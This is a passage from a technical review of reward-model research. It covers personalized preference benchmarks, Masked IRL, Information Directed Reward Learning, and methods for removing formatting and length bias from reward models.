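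It can be very uncertain which of two answers a particular person would prefer, even when both are good. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which one answer meets a particular user's requirements and the other is written to avoid them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer an average of more than 4.5 out of 5 for factual accuracy. For meeting the user's requirements, the averages were at least 4.84 for the answers meant to meet them and at most 1.49 for the answers meant to avoid them.

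The best reward model chose correctly in at most 75.94% of pairs in any subject area. That is surprisingly high, because the models had no information about the user in this test. Ma and colleagues suggest that personal requirements partly overlap with what most people like. The answers that missed the requirements also scored slightly lower for general helpfulness, which may also have helped the models choose correctly.

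### Varying values and style separately

Telling a model what a particular user wants should remove much of this uncertainty. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave models the preferences of invented users whose values and style preferences varied independently. It took 18 sets of values from respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, and combined each with 16 sets of style preferences covering length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth.

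Ghate and colleagues had GPT-4o write pairs of answers to 24 questions, such as whether to believe in God, with the answers in each pair leaning towards opposite values. GPT-4o then rewrote the answers in contrasting styles. Some test pairs differed only in values, some only in style and some in both, giving 165,888 comparisons. The team tested two reward models from Skywork and four general language models prompted to act as judges.

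The best model was right 42% of the time with no information about the user, and about 75% of the time with the full profile, which had about 200 statements about values and four about style. Accuracy exceeded 99% when the profile contained only the relevant statements, so the main difficulty was finding them in a long profile. The table gives rounded average accuracy for four of the models when they chose without first writing out their reasoning.

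| Model | Style profile only | Values and style, no priority given | Values take priority | Style takes priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini (judge) | 59% | 66% | 66% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 62% | 70% | 71% | 68% |
| Skywork, built on Llama | 58% | 57% | 56% | 59% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen | 60% | 63% | 62% | 63% |

Adding the user's values to the style profile helped the two judges by 7 to 8 points, but it helped one Skywork model by only 3 points and made the other slightly worse. Asking GPT-4.1 Mini to reason in writing before choosing raised its accuracy from 66% to 73% when values took priority.

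In the clearest test, models chose between an answer with the user's preferred values and one in the user's preferred style, without being told which mattered more. All six chose the preferred style more often, on average in roughly two of three choices, a gap of 33 percentage points. The gap was largest for the Skywork model built on Qwen, at 47 points. In the tests that stated which mattered more, the dedicated reward models and the smaller judges followed style better than values, while the larger judges made more use of values.

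The contrast in style may have been easier to see. The long answers averaged 218 words and the short ones 49, while the contrast in values could be mild. Both published answers about belief in God call it a personal matter, and Ghate and colleagues note that the less suitable answer about abortion was sometimes only more neutral. The models still favoured style when each profile had four statements about values and four about style, so the profile's many statements about values don't explain the result.

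The models also had preferences without a profile. They disagreed about abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted, so separately built models can disagree about contested values in full answers as well as in single words. But people around the world differ greatly on how important God is, and all six models leaned towards answers that gave God little importance, so model disagreement would not have prompted anyone to ask a religious user about it.

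## Methods that specify which disagreements count

The choice of target data for DivDis indirectly determines which differences between hypotheses matter. Other methods are more explicit. Masked IRL uses a person's instruction to identify which features the reward should ignore. Information Directed Reward Learning selects only queries whose answers could change what the system does. Several methods from 2026 remove the influence of formatting or length from existing reward models, so that these features can no longer cause disagreement.

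### Naming the features that matter

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations instead of comparisons. Someone who guides a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee along a curved path may want it to avoid a laptop, stay close to a person or simply move in curves. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses an instruction to narrow down these possibilities.

The method works as follows:

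1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers that represent the scene, such as the positions of the gripper, laptop and person. It marks each number as relevant or irrelevant.
2. A reward network learns to give high rewards to the demonstrated paths.
3. During training, the program adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and penalises any change in the reward.

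The full loss is

L = L_IRL + λ · Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · | r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ) |

L_IRL measures how well the reward explains the demonstrations, ℓ is the instruction, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is scene s with noise added to its jth number. The mask mⱼ is 1 if that number is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the instruction is "Stay away from the laptop", and slightly moving the person changes the reward by 0.4. This adds 0.4 to the penalty before weighting by λ, while the same change from moving the laptop adds nothing. The penalty therefore counts against a hypothesis that relies on the person's position, even if it fits every demonstration.

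A simpler approach is to replace the irrelevant numbers with zeros. This worked with perfect masks but did poorly with GPT-4o's, probably because the network can't recover a number that GPT-4o wrongly removed. With a penalty, the network can still use that number if the demonstrations strongly suggest it matters.

Hwang and colleagues simulated people with 242 different preferences. For each of five features, such as distance from the laptop, a person could want more, want less or not care. The networks trained on 40 preferences, then adapted to 30 new ones. On the new preferences, Masked IRL did at least as well as a network that received the instruction without a mask at predicting which of two paths the person would prefer. The network without a mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do comparably well.

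The researchers also tested new preferences on a real robot arm without further training, using demonstrations from two experts. They measured regret, the true reward lost by following the path the model scored highest instead of the best available path. Regret was 44.8% lower with GPT-4o's masks than without masks, and 59.4% lower with perfect masks.

Real instructions are often vaguer than "Stay away from the laptop". When the instruction was only "Stay away" or "Table", another model, GPT-5, compared the demonstration with the shortest path and suggested what the person might have meant. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. The task was fairly easy. The person cared about only one of three objects and wanted the arm either near it or far from it, so a single random guess would be right a third to half of the time.

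The next table shows how accurate the masks were.

| Instruction | Share of numbers marked relevant that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that the mask included |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.9% | 100% |
| Ambiguous | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by GPT-5 | 70.5% | 88.2% |

Marking too many numbers as relevant leaves some ambiguity, which further demonstrations can resolve. Missing a relevant number is worse, because the penalty then trains the reward to ignore something the person cares about. Hwang and colleagues trained one reward at a time. If a developer used the same faulty mask for a whole ensemble, all its members would share the error.

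Applying this to language models would be harder. The robot's scene has separate numbers for the laptop's position, so a program can change them and leave everything else alone. A written answer has no separate numbers for length and honesty, so changing its length means rewriting it, which may also make it vaguer or more cautious.

### Asking only what could change a decision

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid having to name the relevant features. In their example, a robot collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. There are four foods, but the robot can take only four steps, and only two routes could be best. Both routes collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that learned the value of every food would need four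 questions instead of two.

The reason is clear from the difference in return, the total reward that a policy (a rule for acting) can expect:

G(π₁) − G(π₂) = Σₛ [ f₁(s) − f₂(s) ] · r(s)

Here f₁(s) and f₂(s) are how often the two policies are expected to visit state s, with later visits counting for less, and r(s) is the reward there. If both policies visit a state equally often, its reward cancels out, however uncertain it is.

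Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) keeps a probability distribution over reward functions. It samples several functions and finds a good policy for each, which gives a set of policies that could plausibly be best. It then picks the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain and selects the query expected to give the most information about that difference.

Lindner and colleagues compared this with a rule of asking the question expected to give the most information about the reward as a whole. In their main model, that is the question whose answer has the highest variance. Simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a simulated expert rated clips of their movements. The table shows regret after 20 questions, so lower is better.

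| How the method chose questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Trying to reduce all the uncertainty was no better than asking questions at random. IDRL concentrated on the part of the corridor the robot was likely to reach next and produced much better policies, without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function overall.

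The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a driving simulation, IDRL did only slightly better than the rule that seeks information about the whole reward. Across eight standard movement tasks, it learned faster on average but did worse than random questions on a few. It also took about 40 hours on the corridor tasks, compared with two or three for the other methods. All the feedback was simulated, so these experiments don't show how well the method works with people who are inconsistent or care about style.

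Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may also leave the reward poorly determined in new situations. If the robot later moves to a kitchen where it can reach the pear, it won't have learned whether the person likes pears. Language models constantly receive new requests, so a question that seems irrelevant to current prompts may matter for later ones.

### Honesty and length again

In the earlier invented example, the highest-variance rule chose pair B, which differs by four units of length (variance 1.44), over pair A, which differs by one unit of honesty (variance 1.00). IDRL's choice depends on which answers could turn out to be best.

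Suppose an honest answer is one unit more honest than a flattering one, and a long answer is four units longer than a short one. The honesty weights are centred on 0.5, so some hypotheses favour flattery. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that a person's reply reveals the exact difference in value between the two answers in a pair. The table shows the largest variance in the value difference between any two candidate answers, before and after each question.

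| Answers the system can give | Centre of the length weights | Variance before | After pair A | After pair B | IDRL asks about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or flattering, each short or long | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | Honesty |
| Honest or flattering, each short or long | 0 | 2.44 | 1.44 | 1.00 | Length |
| Only short and honest, or long and flattering | 0 | 2.44 | 1.44 | 1.00 | Length |

When the length weights are centred on 1.5, five standard deviations above zero, almost every hypothesis rewards length. The only candidates are a long honest answer and a long flattering one, so length cancels out and IDRL's query tests honesty. This is better than the variance rule, which would still have chosen pair B. But if every hypothesis is wrong to reward length, IDRL's queries won't reveal the error.

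When the length weights are centred on 0, half the hypotheses favour long answers and half favour short ones. Length now affects which answer ranks highest, so disagreement about length counts. If all four answers are available, the person's reply determines only how much the system pads its answers, and the question about honesty comes next. If the only choices are a short honest answer and a long flattering one, the same reply could determine whether the system is honest.

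The variances are the same in these two cases, although most people would care much more about the second. IDRL can identify questions that affect a decision, but its only measure of whether the decision matters to anyone is the rewards it is still learning.

### Removing style from existing reward models

Another approach is to remove nuisance features from each reward model before comparing their scores. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for Markdown formatting without retraining the models. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

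GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 pairs of answers, each pair with the same wording in Markdown and in plain text. Sun and colleagues looked for features that were consistently more active on the Markdown version and chose the top ten. Whenever the reward model scored an answer, their program set those ten features to zero and passed the edited activity on to the rest of the network.

They tested the result on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs better answers with worse ones in different styles. The better answer is longer or more heavily formatted in Easy comparisons, the worse answer is in Hard ones, and the styles match in Normal ones. All six Llama-based reward models in the main test were far more accurate on Easy comparisons (84% to 92%) than on Hard ones (34% to 54%), so they all favoured elaborate answers.

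In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted the training data instead. They estimated how giving each training comparison more weight would affect the reward model's performance on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. They then calculated weights that should make the model worse on Easy comparisons and better on Hard ones, and retrained it with those weights.

The next table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. Sun and colleagues tested the subtraction method for comparison. It subtracts the average difference in internal activity between Markdown and plain answers.

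| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM, average of six models | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 |
| Subtraction, average of the same six | −46.5 | −22.0 | +14.6 |
| Reweighted training data, one Gemma model | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |

Judged only on the Hard comparisons, subtraction looks like the best method, but it damaged the models badly. Some loss on Easy comparisons is expected, because style had been helping the models there. The Normal comparisons are a fairer check on whether a model can still identify a good answer.

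The features that Sun and colleagues found in one Skywork model also improved Hard accuracy in the five other Llama-based models, though with larger losses on Easy comparisons. Reward models built on Llama therefore seem to represent formatting in much the same way. An ensemble of them could easily share a formatting bias, which editing the models could reduce.

*One Bias After Another* uses a simpler edit. It takes the difference between a reward model's average internal representations of long and short answers as a "length direction", and removes that component from every answer's representation before scoring. The paper reports that similar edits also reduced biases against expressions of uncertainty and towards answers in certain positions. Applying all the edits together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. These results suggest that a simpler edit can be enough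 for some biases, although Sun and colleagues call sparse features a prerequisite for removing bias effectively.

The simple edit didn't work for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favoured agreeing with the user in 24% to 63% of cases, on questions that each could otherwise get right. Removing an "agreement direction" couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Style may be easier to remove because it is less closely related to whether an answer is good.

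None of these studies measured whether the edits changed what the reward models disagreed about. If two hypotheses differ only in how much they reward length, removing length should make them agree. But if the honest answers in the training data were also the long ones, the "length direction" might partly represent honesty, and removing it could hide a disagreement that people would want to settle.

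### A correction that passed its test and then failed

A reward model can appear free of length bias on test data and still favour long or short answers when developers use it. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) proposed fitting a smooth curve of score against length across many answers, then subtracting that curve from the scores. In May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues tested this correction on five reward models.

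The correction almost eliminated the correlation between score and length across all answers to a set of general prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark, reducing its average size from 0.316 to 0.037. But in best-of-N selection, a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N answers to the same prompt, so only the correlation within each prompt matters. The table shows this within-prompt correlation for the four newer models with N = 64. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

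| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |

On AlpacaEval, three of the four ended up with a stronger length bias than before, now in favour of shorter answers. All four ended up with a stronger bias on the mathematics problems, where they favoured longer answers.

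For example, suppose one prompt asks for a fact, and its answers of 50 and 100 words both score 1. Another asks for an essay, and its answers of 450 and 500 words both score 5. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but across all four answers the score rises by about 0.01 per word. Subtracting that trend removes the overall correlation but makes the longer answer to each prompt score about half a point lower than the shorter one.

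On AlpacaEval, the corrected scores led to slightly worse selections for two of the five reward models and slightly better ones for two others. On the mathematics problems, the share of the Allen model's selections that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing a length direction from the models' internal activity worked better. It reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.10 to 0.04.

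A correction that controls length can make a model more overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for each token from its reward. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty caused neither change in accuracy nor the rise in confidence. The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, and that reward models already tend to score confident answers highly.

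They also prove that no score computed only on fixed test data can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. In their proof, they keep the reward model, the correction and the test data the same and change only the language model being trained. Removing a reward for length changes the true reward by −ρ/β, where ρ is the correlation between length and quality in the language model's answers and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The correction therefore helps when the model's longer answers tend to be worse and does harm when they tend to be better.

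If a developer corrects reward hypotheses for length before comparing them, the hypotheses may all come to favour a different nuisance feature, such as confidence or flattery. The developer therefore needs to check the length, confidence and flattery of the answers that the corrected rewards select.

### Who decides what is a nuisance?

A common objection to all these methods is that someone must decide what counts as a nuisance. That is a value judgement, and the purpose of comparing hypotheses was to help people make such judgements. If the developer wrongly treats a feature as a nuisance, the hypotheses no longer disagree about it, so nobody gets the chance to object.

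The objection applies most directly to methods that remove a feature from every answer. Headings that one reader considers decoration may be essential to another who navigates with a screen reader. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of reducing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. *Patterning in Practice* took its definition of style from the benchmark. Training the model to rely less on style also made it much worse at judging answers to sensitive requests that an assistant should fulfil. Wang and colleagues traced most of this decline to a small class of training comparisons. A more detailed target improved overall accuracy on RM-Bench but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points.

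IDRL doesn't require a list of nuisance features, but someone still has to choose the situations in which the candidate policies are compared. If a value never affects the outcome in those situations, IDRL will never generate a question about it.

One reply is that people can often tell what is relevant more easily than they can specify a reward. Someone may know that the laptop matters without knowing how many centimetres of clearance are worth a longer path. Relevance also takes less information to specify. In the simulation by Hwang and colleagues, knowing that only the table and laptop matter leaves four of the 242 possible preferences, because the person can want the arm near to or far from each object. Demonstrations can then settle which of the four is right.

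The evidence for this reply is indirect. The *Masked IRL* results show that information about relevance is useful, even when a language model supplies it imperfectly. Ghate and colleagues' experiment with user profiles also supports this, since the best model did much better when the profile contained only the relevant statements. But neither study tested how easily people judge relevance. The simulated instructions in *Masked IRL* came from a program that had access to the true preference, and the demonstrations on the real arm came from two experts following preferences assigned to them.

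Relevance may also be harder to judge in written answers than in a room with a laptop and a table. Even the researchers who sorted annotators' disagreements by cause agreed with one another only moderately. A person who says that length shouldn't matter may still choose the longer answer because it seems more thorough, and that may be the right choice.

The judgement can be revised, though. Masked IRL's penalty lets demonstrations outweigh a mistaken mask, and Hwang and colleagues suggest asking people to correct the masks. A developer could do something similar with reward hypotheses by showing a person two versions of an answer that differ only in the suspected nuisance feature. If the person has no preference, the developer can discount disagreements about that feature for similar prompts. If the person does have a preference, the developer should include the feature among the things to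 ask about.

Researchers could test the reply directly by having the same people mark which features should matter for a set of prompts and, separately, compare pairs of answers. They could then see which task took less time, which gave more consistent results when repeated a few days later, and which better predicted the answers that people chose on new prompts.
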